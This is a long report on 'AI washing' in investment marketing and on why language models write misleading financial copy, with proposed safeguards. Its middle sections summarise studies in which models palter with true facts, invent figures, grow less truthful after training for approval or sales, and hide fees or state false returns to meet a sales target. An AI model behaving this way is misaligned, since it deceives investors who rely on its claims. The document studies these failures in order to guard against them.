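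Cryptoaiml allegedly took about $12.5 million from more than 300 people. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes WhatsApp groups in which Cryptoaiml's operators posed as executives of real investment firms and claimed a "98% accuracy rate" for their AI trading signals. Customers saw invented profits on a dashboard, and when they tried to withdraw money, the operators demanded more to unlock their accounts. The SEC charged fraud under Rule 10b-5 and Sections 206(1) and 206(2) of the Advisers Act. No court has yet ruled on the merits.

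One way to tell theft from AI washing is to ask whether the same case would exist without the AI claim. Cryptoaiml's customers would have lost the same money if it had promised a human trader instead, whereas the SEC would not have had that case against Delphia if the firm had never mentioned AI or algorithms. Rimar falls in between, because it had real clients but Liptz spent about $200,000 of its money on himself. Theft cases show that the term "AI" attracts victims, but they offer little help to a firm deciding how to describe a real product.

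Rimar may still be the SEC's most recent AI-washing case against a working investment adviser. If so, advisers have had little new official guidance since 2024 on how to word AI claims, apart from what they can infer from Presto.

### Suits by investors and the FTC

Private investors have been more active. CRA (2026) counted 87 securities class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. Most contain several types of AI-related allegation, of which AI washing is only one. Plaintiffs usually claim that a public company misled its shareholders. Advertisements to a bank's customers have a different audience, but they raise the same question of what words such as "AI-powered" convey.

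Law360 (2025) analysed nine rulings on motions to dismiss these suits and found AI cases no more likely than average to survive. According to Mealey's (2026), a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed one against a data engineering company in April 2026 because the investor had not adequately alleged that the statements were false, were made with scienter or caused the loss.

The distinction between puffery and specific claims also matters in AI washing cases. In a 2025 case against GigaCloud, a New York federal court dismissed descriptions of the strength of the company's technology as "vague corporate-speak", which the Daily Journal contrasts with the investors' more specific allegations. A 2026 Delaware ruling was more favorable to investors. *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary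 judgment in a fraud case. A company that attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product may be liable for fraud and cannot always dismiss the claim as puffery.

Courts may be too quick to assume that vague praise has no effect. Keystone notes that even general statements about AI can change what investors expect a company to earn. A reasonable investor might ignore "best in class" but pay attention to "AI", because the word describes how the business works and most outsiders cannot check the claim.

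A pending suit against Oddity Tech, a beauty and wellness company, could test what "AI" means. Investors allege that Oddity exaggerated its AI, which a short seller's report had described as a basic questionnaire, according to Bloomberg Industry Group's *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (2026). Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so the description comes from an interested party. If the description is accurate, the dispute will be about whether customers and investors expect more from "AI" than questions with preset answers.

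The FTC can act even when no investor is involved. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, writes that the FTC has penalised financial technology and cybersecurity companies for falsely advertising AI-powered security features. Its method would also cover misleading implications about products that do use AI. Suppose a payment app advertises that "AI watches your account day and night". Many customers would take this to mean that the app stops most fraud. If the AI only sends a weekly list of unusual payments, the FTC could challenge that implied claim.

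### What the SEC's enforcement director said

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director since May 2026, said in an October 30 interview that the agency is examining what AI companies tell investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He said its main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information", and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to make them. He also said that AI had made scams cheaper to produce in bulk, and that brokers and other firms need processes to protect retail investors.

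Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* distinguishes the two types of fraud that the SEC's enforcement chief has in mind: using AI to deceive people on social media, and failing to disclose a company's use of AI properly. Neither is quite the same as an adviser's exaggerated brochure. He gave the interview amid fears of a bubble in AI shares, and EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that Reuters named no company under examination. He was warning companies that sell shares, and only indirectly firms that sell portfolios.

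Earlier SEC statements give more detail, although none is a binding rule. In 2024 Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, said that public companies should have a reasonable basis for their claims about AI and tell investors what that basis is. That June, SEC staff said they would consider whether a company's AI disclosures reflected its own circumstances and whether it had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies selling securities define what they mean by AI.

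The SEC may also get better at finding false claims. WilmerHale expects the agency's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to spot anomalies sooner. Global Predictions, for example, advertised more than $6 billion in assets on its platform but reported in its SEC filing that it managed none. The two figures may measure different things, but software could flag such a gap for an examiner.

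### Do these cases reach implied claims?

Most of these cases punish plain lies. Davis Polk's lawyers thought the issue in the first two was very simple, since an adviser may not say it uses an AI model when it does not. That rule helps little with a firm that uses some AI and lets readers assume it uses more. The most common exaggerations are probably of this kind. Velikodny cites regression models and spreadsheet tools sold as AI, and "AI-driven" trading strategies that follow simple fixed rules.

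Claims to use AI are harder to disprove because the term has no fixed meaning. Many textbooks treat regression as a form of machine learning, so a firm that fits a line through past prices could call the result AI and find an expert to support the claim. Official usage is also inconsistent, and WilmerHale notes that the federal government now refers to AI as "super intelligence".

Those who think existing law is enough argue that regulators never needed a definition of AI. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations* notes that the advisers' conduct would have broken the Marketing Rule no matter which technology they had misdescribed. Corporate Compliance Insights likewise describes the government's approach as applying established fraud principles to new claims.

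Presto supports that reply. Its speech recognition was AI on any ordinary definition, and the company still misled investors about who owned it and how much work it did. An older case, recounted by Velikodny, also supports the reply. BNY Mellon's investment adviser paid a $1.5 million penalty for marketing funds as having undergone environmental, social and governance quality reviews when it had no documented review for many of the holdings. The SEC found the overall impression misleading without relying on a false statistic. A claim that AI reviews every investment could mislead in the same way.

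Velikodny would go further and have the SEC treat every unsubstantiated AI claim as material and require audit trails for algorithms. The first proposal goes too far. A broker that wrongly says AI checks the spelling in its newsletter has made a false claim, but no sensible investor would choose a broker for that reason, and the materiality test exists to screen out such cases. Audit trails would be more useful, because they would show whether a claim about the software's role was true.

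Existing law therefore seems adequate for claims about what AI does, but less clearly so for a bare label. If a firm writes only "AI-powered", and the software is a regression that does choose the investments, a regulator would have to prove that readers expected something more advanced and that the difference mattered to them. No case described here settles that issue. A survey could show what readers expect, though the answer might change within a year or two as people's idea of AI changes.

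### What "AI Portfolio" implies

Northlake's name for its portfolio supports several readings, and each needs different evidence.

| What a client may infer | Evidence that would support it | Northlake's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI influences which investments the managers choose | Records of decisions that the AI changed or could have changed | The score has never changed a trade |
| AI makes most of the decisions | A log of trades that the software started | No evidence |
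| The AI is Northlake's own | Ownership or development records | It buys the score from another company |
| AI improved the return | A comparison with the same portfolio run without AI | The return would have been the same |
| The portfolio holds shares in AI companies | A list of holdings | Depends on the holdings |

The reading about influence matters most because nearly any client would draw it from the name. Northlake's best defence is that a check can be useful without changing anything, as a smoke alarm is in a house that never burns. That would be reasonable if Northlake had written a rule before the trades that a low score blocks a purchase, and if every purchase had passed. Without such a rule, the managers may simply have ignored the score, in which case it played no part in the portfolio.

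Northlake's advertisement implies that its AI improves returns, which is much harder to prove than that the AI influences trades. Suppose another adviser's AI does change trades, and its portfolio gains 18% with the AI and would have gained 17% without it. A one-point difference in a single year could easily be luck. If the gap between the two versions varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points a year, it would take about (2 × 3 ÷ 1)² = 36 years to detect a true advantage of 1 point at the usual threshold of two standard errors. A firm could document within months that its AI affects decisions, yet never be able to show that it improves clients' returns.

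The claim about ownership is weaker because "Northlake AI Portfolio" could mean either a portfolio that uses Northlake's AI or Northlake's portfolio that uses AI. After *Presto*, a cautious firm would name its supplier and ask how the supplier produces the score. If people rate the texts by hand, Northlake's advertisement contains the third kind of AI washing without Northlake knowing it.

Some clients might instead expect the portfolio to hold shares in AI companies. The phrase "Draws on millions of data points" makes this less likely, but clients may see the name on its own in a list of products. A registered fund whose name suggests a particular investment focus generally has to invest at least 80% of its assets in that focus. Gensler said the SEC's 2023 update to its rules covered themes and strategies including AI (CFO Brew, 2024). The 80% rule would not apply to Northlake's portfolio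 unless it were a registered fund, and a test based on holdings would be little help in determining whether software chose them.

There is no comparable threshold for how much AI a method must use before its name can include the term. The name would still be an exaggeration if the score had changed 2 of 400 trades, but it would be easy to defend if the score had changed 200. Firms between these cases would do better to leave AI out of the name and describe what it does in a sentence, such as "Before each purchase, our managers check a purchased score that rates how positive the news about a company is." Clients can then judge how useful the check is, and examiners can verify that it took place.

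## Why language models write misleading financial copy

If an employee gives a generative system a page of facts about the Northlake AI Portfolio and asks for a short, upbeat advertisement, the system could easily write one much like Northlake's, giving the gain before fees and omitting the 22% fall. This can happen without anyone asking the system to mislead, and for several reasons that need different remedies. For example, checking the copy against the accounts will catch an invented return, but not an accurate return stated without the fee.

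Few experiments have tested marketing copy on real investors. Most of the evidence comes from studies of shopping, politics and simulated advice, so applying it to financial advertising takes some judgement.

### Invented facts

A language model produces likely text, and a false number can be as likely as a true one. The best recent figures on financial writing come from Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 public companies. One agent was built on GPT-5.5 and another on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave the agents each company's official filings for the quarter and told them not to include unsupported figures. They then split the memos into 77,272 claims and used software to check each claim against the same filings.

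The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent. But each memo made about 50 to 60 claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Nothing in a memo's wording shows the reader which claim is wrong.

Agents made false statements even though they had the right documents and were barred from using unsupported numbers. Many of the errors distorted real facts. Agents gave a growth figure the wrong sign, read the wrong row of a table, or confused two measures of cash flow. The GPT-5.5 agent said 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had.

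An email with three factual claims, each with a 1.3% chance of being wrong, would contain an error about 4% of the time (1 − 0.987³), or in roughly 1,900 emails in a mailing of 50,000. The real rate might be lower, because copying three supplied figures is easier than summarising a filing. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked. The paper leaves blank the results of its check on claims the software accepted, so it is unclear how many errors the software missed.

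### Sales prose that leaves out the risk

A model's training text includes many advertisements, which usually say more about benefits than drawbacks. A model asked to write an advertisement therefore tends to produce copy with the same imbalance. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments described here do not separate imitation from the effects of later training.

In one example from *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o-mini to pitch a fund with high risks and opaque strategies, and had a user say he assumed the risks weren't really a concern. The reply acknowledged that every investment carries some risk and advised him to consider his tolerance for it. But it never told him plainly that his assumption was wrong, and it presented the fund's opacity as an advantage that let the managers "operate with flexibility and seize opportunities quickly".

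### Paltering and the implied claim

Misleading people with true statements is called *paltering*. One example from Liang and colleagues is a sales line about a fund's strong past returns that omits its high risks. Northlake's 18% is misleading in the same way.

When a firm palters, the false message its audience takes away is usually an implied claim in the legal sense. Definitions of paltering generally require the speaker to be trying to mislead, but the FTC's test for an implied claim does not.

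An experiment on conspiracy theories shows that a model can mislead people even when it mostly tells the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

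When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points, and 22.8% of the model's checkable claims were false. The share of false claims fell to 5.9% when the model was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points.

The instruction removed most of the false claims and more than half of the effect on belief. The remaining effect seems to have come largely from true facts that the model selected or arranged to suggest a false conclusion. The researchers had told the model to persuade people of something usually false. An honest firm would not do that, but a firm that tells a model to sell a mediocre fund using only true statements gives it a similar task.

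### Training on human approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters who cannot check the facts may rate a pleasing false answer above a disappointing true one.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer choosing among three products could see only their prices and asked about a particular feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about that feature in the cheapest product. They compared models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small open model, told the customer that the product had the feature.

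| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information does not say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction improved too, and more than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating. The researchers used separate multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true. After training, its claims to customers were much less closely tied to those estimates, so the problem was not simply that the model had become worse at recognising the facts. Better information alone might not have fixed it.

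Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping test. The loss in customers' outcomes associated with it nearly doubled, making it more harmful than unsupported claims. Paltering rose by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants gave advice or recommended products.

These results show that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but they do not measure the effect in current commercial systems. The two trained models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction more narrowly than commercial training usually does. The paltering figures also depend on ratings generated by another model. Those ratings matched the majority view of human reviewers 70% to 90% of the time, but the reviewers often disagreed with each other. The figures in the table are more reliable, because it is easier to tell whether an assistant claimed a feature than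 whether it paltered.

This problem is especially likely with financial products, because their costs and losses may emerge only years later. Ratings collected at the end of a chat would reward a reassuring answer before anyone knew whether it was justified.

### Optimising for sales

A firm can also train a model directly on what sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for electronic products from Amazon, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. Throughout, the models were instructed to stay true to the product description.

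The researchers then compared the trained models' pitches with those of the original models, and used GPT-4o to flag misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Share of sales won against the original model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
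| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training with comments, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, details that were not in the product description.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look sharper than the table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its sales hardly changed, which does not seem to fit a trade-off.

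Misrepresentation in the sales task rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and type of simulated customer, but in four the rise was smaller than the variation between repeated checks. An increase from 2.28% to 2.60% would mean 160 more misleading messages in a mailing of 50,000.

The customers were GPT-4o-mini playing assigned characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They had no savings to lose and no outside knowledge to help them catch a false claim. El and Zou also ran an online survey of real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's copy in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, but only 38 people made those choices, so the figure is less precise than 925 choices would suggest. The survey also does not show whether the copy misled them. GPT-4o's judgements matched human reviewers' on 18 of the 20 sales pitches they checked.

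Advertising platforms are already training models in a similar way. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by current and former Meta employees, describes AdLlama, an advertising model they trained with a second model's scores and then A/B tested. A bank that used such a system would face the same problem as Credit Karma, because these tests do not measure whether customers understood the offer.

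### A sales target without any training

A sales target in the prompt may be enough to make a model write false statements. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on simulated economic tasks, 828 in all. In some tasks the user asked the model to break a rule, while in others the model had only a performance goal, such as gathering more client money. In one advice case, a client mentioned a competitor's higher return, and the model could either claim a matching return or state the product's actual one.

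In the advice and credit cases, the models gave false information in 31% to 71% of their actions when given only a goal. GPT-5.4 did so in 52%. When the user explicitly asked them to falsify information, six of the eight models never complied, and the highest rate was 12%. Safety training seems to help the models refuse obvious requests to lie, but an ordinary sales target doesn't contain such a request.

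When the models designed offers for an online platform, they hid fees in 29% to 91% of their actions without being asked, and most did so more often when a user requested it.

These percentages exclude cases in which the model took no action, which was common for one model. Another model drafted the test cases to create a conflict between a goal and a rule, so the results show what can happen under pressure but not how often a bank's chatbot would lie in normal use.

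A conflict of interest can have a similar effect. When Liang and colleagues told commercial models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, GPT-4o-mini paltered (misled with true statements) 9.7% more, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 26.7% more unverified claims. A financial firm's chatbot nearly always has this conflict, because it advises the customer on behalf of the seller.

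### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

The largest study of this question is about British politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They measured how far each person's opinion moved and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. About 81% were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

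The most effective prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than one that simply told it to be persuasive. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent the reply it ranked highest. For open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

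In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six, and 16% of them were inaccurate. The most persuasive systems therefore made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were false, and models made more mistakes when they included more claims. A firm that wants to sell honestly might therefore lose little persuasive power by removing false claims. But the study checked claims individually, so it would have missed true claims that created a false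 impression.

Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. If investors respond the same way, a misleading chatbot could do more harm than a misleading brochure. Political opinions are a weak guide to investment decisions, though, because buying a fund costs money, unlike changing an opinion.

### Tailoring changes the audience

When a system writes a different message for each client, the audience whose interpretation matters legally also changes. "Our clients sleep better" could therefore be harmless in an email to a pension fund's analyst but deceptive in one to a recently retired client.

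A tailoring system can also mislead people with true facts by choosing which ones each person sees. It might tell ambitious clients about the 18% and nervous ones about sleeping better, so neither group hears about the 22% fall. A reviewer who approved both sentences as accurate could miss this, because the problem is how the system matched the sentences to readers.

Tailoring copy to customers may not increase sales much. In the British study, giving models information about the participants increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. A financial firm knows more about its clients' money and worries than those researchers knew about their participants, so its gain could be larger. If it isn't, the firm would have to check thousands of extra versions for very little benefit.

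Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while age made no reliable difference. A system that learned from past sales could end up focusing on the clients who trust it most, even if no one at the firm chose to target them.

### What instructions and newer training change

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its false claims by about three-quarters, partly because the model did not argue for the conspiracy theory at all in 15% of conversations. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports widespread fraud in simulated markets where model "experts" with a selfish goal or no stated goal sold services to less informed buyers. Goals that gave weight to other people's interests eliminated the fraud in one of the settings. The wording of a sales chatbot's objective may therefore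 matter as much as the facts it receives.

Customers can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that an instruction of about thirty tokens from the user stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except harmful ones. But few bank customers would know to add such an instruction, and harmful products are the ones they most need protection from.

Naming a specific duty also seems to help models comply with it. In Ling and colleagues' advice cases, the models almost never left out mandatory risk disclosures, even when the client was eager to leave, although the same models often gave false information to meet a target. They may be more likely to include a risk warning when told it is required than when asked only for an attractive advertisement.

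Newer training has helped some models much more than others. Costello and colleagues also told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and gave them permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theories in only 21% of conversations, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. People who talked to it ended up believing the theories less. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time, and their share of false claims ranged from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. All four were leading models when the researchers tested them, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse to mislead.

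The results for finance are just as uneven. Across all of Ling and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 broke a rule in 10.7% of its actions, compared with 40.6% for the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B. But in the advice and credit cases with only a performance goal, GPT-5.4 gave false information more often, at 52% compared with 31% for Qwen2.5-7B. A firm choosing a model by its overall score would have missed the weakness most relevant to selling investments.

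## Safeguards for AI-written financial marketing

Suppose an employee asks Northlake's generative system to write a short email telling a retired client about the firm's AI Portfolio. Northlake can add several safeguards between that request and the archived copy, each of which catches a different kind of fault. Software can check figures fairly easily, but a false impression built from correct figures is much harder to catch. In tests, both models and people missed many faults of this kind.

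### A store of approved facts

The system should work from a store of facts, such as the portfolio's return, that someone at the firm has already verified.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved claim | The portfolio gained 16.2% last year after fees |
| Evidence | Year-end account values and the fee calculation |
| Must appear with | Returns for the required periods; the 22% fall |
| Person responsible | Head of performance reporting |
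| Expires | When newer figures are available |

The store also needs unfavourable facts, such as the 6% average across Northlake's five portfolios. If it contains only selling points, later checks cannot use it to detect when marketing copy omits an unfavourable fact.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, show how much access to the original text can help AI models check financial writing. They had GPT-4.1 make small misleading changes to paragraphs of financial news, such as raising a company's revenue growth from 8% to 28%. Without examples to learn from, the best of 14 models correctly judged whether a paragraph on its own was genuine only 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. When models saw the original beside the altered version, they identified the type of change 85% to 97% of the time. This gap slightly overstates the benefit of having the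 original, because in the second task the models already knew that something had changed.

Training can also help. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) reports 95% to 96% accuracy from models trained for the single-paragraph task. Those models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style of rewriting, which would not help with other errors. Training on old news also doesn't give a model the data it needs to check whether Northlake's portfolio gained 16.2% or 17.2%.

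### Writing only from the store

Instructing a model to use only approved facts is a weak safeguard. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested had such an instruction and still misstated figures from the documents they were given. It is safer to have the model write a placeholder, such as "The portfolio gained NET_RETURN last year", and let ordinary code insert the figure from the store of approved facts. The code can then block any draft that contains a digit it did not insert. It should also check for words such as "doubled" and "a fifth", which state quantities without digits.

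This would stop an invented return of 24%. It would not stop "Our clients sleep better", which contains no figure, or prevent the model from picking only the most flattering facts.

### Why "gained 18%" passes a fact check

The next safeguard splits the draft into claims and looks for evidence to support each one. Suppose the store also holds the return before fees, and the system produces the original Northlake advertisement.

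| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The portfolio gained 18% last year | Accounts, before fees | Pass |
| It draws on millions of data points | Supplier's description of the sentiment score | Probably pass |
| Clients sleep better | None | Fail, or skipped as opinion |

The advertisement's two most misleading claims pass because the checker compares each with a record separately, while a reader puts them together. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, explain why even a rigorous logical check can miss this. In formal logic, "A and B" is true whenever A and B are both true. But people who read that John "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" assume that the fight came first, and often that it helped cause the break-up. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is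 misleading even though both halves are true.

The "and" in Northlake's advertisement links the data points to the 18% in the same way. The software misses the omitted fee because the draft contains no statement about fees from which to extract a claim.

### Checking what readers will infer

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy they call claim expansion, in which a model lists the conclusions people are likely to draw from a statement and the system checks those too. For the Northlake advertisement, the list should include that a client's money grew by 18%, that AI helped produce the gain, and that the portfolio is low-risk. The store contradicts all three if it also records that the sentiment score has never changed a trade.

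One paper proposes scoring a statement by the proportion of its inferences that the system can verify. This seems the wrong measure for advertising. If a model lists 20 inferences and 19 are harmless and true, the advertisement scores 95% even if the last one is that clients cannot lose money. A firm should hold back a draft if any material inference is false. The proposal is also untested, and the paper acknowledges that a model may invent inferences no reader would draw.

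The more direct method is to ask readers what they understand from the advertisement, as copy-testing surveys do. This is practical for a brochure or a template but not for thousands of individual emails, so firms may be tempted to use models in place of human readers.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested this idea by repeating three studies of ordinary people's legal judgements, with models as the participants. He used a fresh session for each answer so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The models usually matched the direction of people's judgements but not the size. In one study, people judged a careless person more harshly if most others took the precaution he had skipped. The difference was 5.0 points on a 21-point scale for people and 9.7 for the models. Like ordinary people, the models also judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than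 fair.

Northlake could run a controlled survey on "Our clients sleep better" using fresh AI sessions in place of investors. If clearly more sessions answered "low risk" with the sentence than without it, Northlake would have good reason to test the sentence on real people. But the result would not show what share of investors would give that answer, and the FTC's test depends on that share.

Other research on simulated respondents is mixed. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a favourable study of 57 consumer surveys, in which GPT-4o achieved about 90% of the correlation expected from a second human survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns against mistaking plausible answers for valid evidence. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites a September 2026 Pew Research Center article on whether AI can replace human survey-takers, whose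 answer was "not really".

Industry benchmarks cited in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) suggest that accuracy also falls as the audience narrows. This is a particular problem for tailored marketing, where the firm needs to know how one group, such as recently retired clients, will read a message. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) treats models as an uneven source of information and recommends using scarce human answers where they add most. For Northlake, that is probably the line about sleep, since the firm can tell without a survey that the 18% omits the fee.

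### Looking for what is missing

Asking a second model "Is anything important missing?" works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 pairs of AI-written medical notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted error. Models that compared each note with the conversation it came from scored the faulty copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the question or asking it eight times did not solve the problem.

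The researchers suggest that the open question gives a model nothing to check, because an omitted fact isn't in the text. Results improved when the system first listed the facts from the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Two versions of this method still missed most omissions. One flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones, while the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

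Unlike a clinic, Northlake can write the list once for each product. For any email that mentions a return, the list might include the return after fees, the required time periods, the largest fall and the results of similar portfolios. A fixed list like this should make the check more reliable, though the study did not test one.

The questions need to cover where a fact appears as well as whether it appears. Both methods failed when the fact missing from one part of the note appeared elsewhere in it. An advertisement could cause a similar failure by leaving the fee out of the headline and mentioning it in a footnote. The answer to "Does the email mention the fee?" would then be yes, while the answer to "Does the return after fees appear beside the 18%?" would be no.

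*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models used to detect misleading omissions in news previews. Standard models missed many of the omissions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, caught more but also raised more false alarms.

### Disclosures that the model cannot edit

Code should also insert required disclosures after the model has finished writing. *In With the Old* (2026), which combined language models with older software for assembling legal documents, found that the models' output sometimes reflected built-in assumptions about how a document should look instead of the instructions. The same problem might lead a model to shorten a risk warning or make it sound more cheerful.

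If an email states a return, the code can place the approved table of returns directly below that figure, in type of the same size. Someone should then check the email on a phone, where the table can end up off the screen.

The effectiveness of a fixed disclosure depends on the rule that triggers it. For example, a disclosure triggered only by percentages would not appear beside "our best year yet".

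### How well models review financial text

The most relevant test for a marketing department comes from the American bank Capital One. In *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) trained small models to check marketing drafts against written requirements. In their example, a draft offers a bank account with no monthly fee for six months, and the requirement is that the draft say when the fee begins.

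The best model caught 74% of the drafts that broke a requirement, and 64% of its flags were correct. Half the test drafts broke a requirement, so it must have wrongly flagged about 41% of the compliant ones. An earlier stage selects the requirements relevant to each draft and finds 89% of them. If the two stages err independently, together they would catch about 66% of violations (0.89 × 0.74). The model is very small by current standards, and the drafts were synthetic. The researchers expect larger models to do better, but they intend the tool for use under human supervision.

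*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot breaches of Chinese financial rules in chatbot answers. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. GPT-5.1 scored 64 out of 100, and a much smaller model the researchers trained for the task scored 85. The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, built both the test and the winning model. The three human experts who labelled the answers initially agreed only 86.9% of the time, so some of the models' errors may reflect uncertainty about the rules.

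General safety filters are a poor substitute for a specialised check. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the financial data company Bloomberg tested several filters on problems such as unauthorised financial advice and disclosure of confidential information. The filters caught between 0% and 25% of the unsafe answers, and the one that caught 25% also flagged 33% of ordinary business questions. Developers had designed these filters mainly for dangers such as violence and hate speech, so the results are weak evidence of what a purpose-built filter could do.

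In *EADC* (2026), a model's compliance scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a legal expert's. This is encouraging, although the comparison covered only 36 answers. The correlation shows that the model ranked answers much as the expert did, but it doesn't show that the model can identify which ones to block.

A vendor's single accuracy figure for its screening tool is close to useless when most messages are sound. If 10% of messages are misleading, a tool that never flags anything is 90% accurate. A firm should ask the vendor for the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately, then measure both on its own copy. Suppose Northlake plants 60 misleading messages and the tool catches 57, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 86% to 98%, so the tool might miss anywhere from about 20 to 140 of every 1,000 misleading messages.

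### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose Northlake's system writes 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are misleading. An automated screen catches 90% of the misleading messages and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It sends 1,350 messages to reviewers (900 misleading and 450 sound) and releases the other 8,650, of which 100, or about 1.2%, are misleading.

More generally, if *m* is the share of messages that mislead, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the misleading share of the released messages is

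m(1 − c) ÷ [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − f)].

The table varies the rates for the same 10,000 messages.

| Case | Misleading at the start | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Sent to reviewers | Misleading messages released | Share of released messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 1,350 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Fewer errors | 100 | 90% | 5% | 585 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Weaker screen | 1,000 | 70% | 5% | 1,150 | 300 | 3.4% |
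| Rates from Purpura and colleagues | 1,000 | 74% | 41% | 4,430 | 260 | 4.7% |
| Omission rates from Fox and colleagues | 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 927 | 631 | 7.0% |

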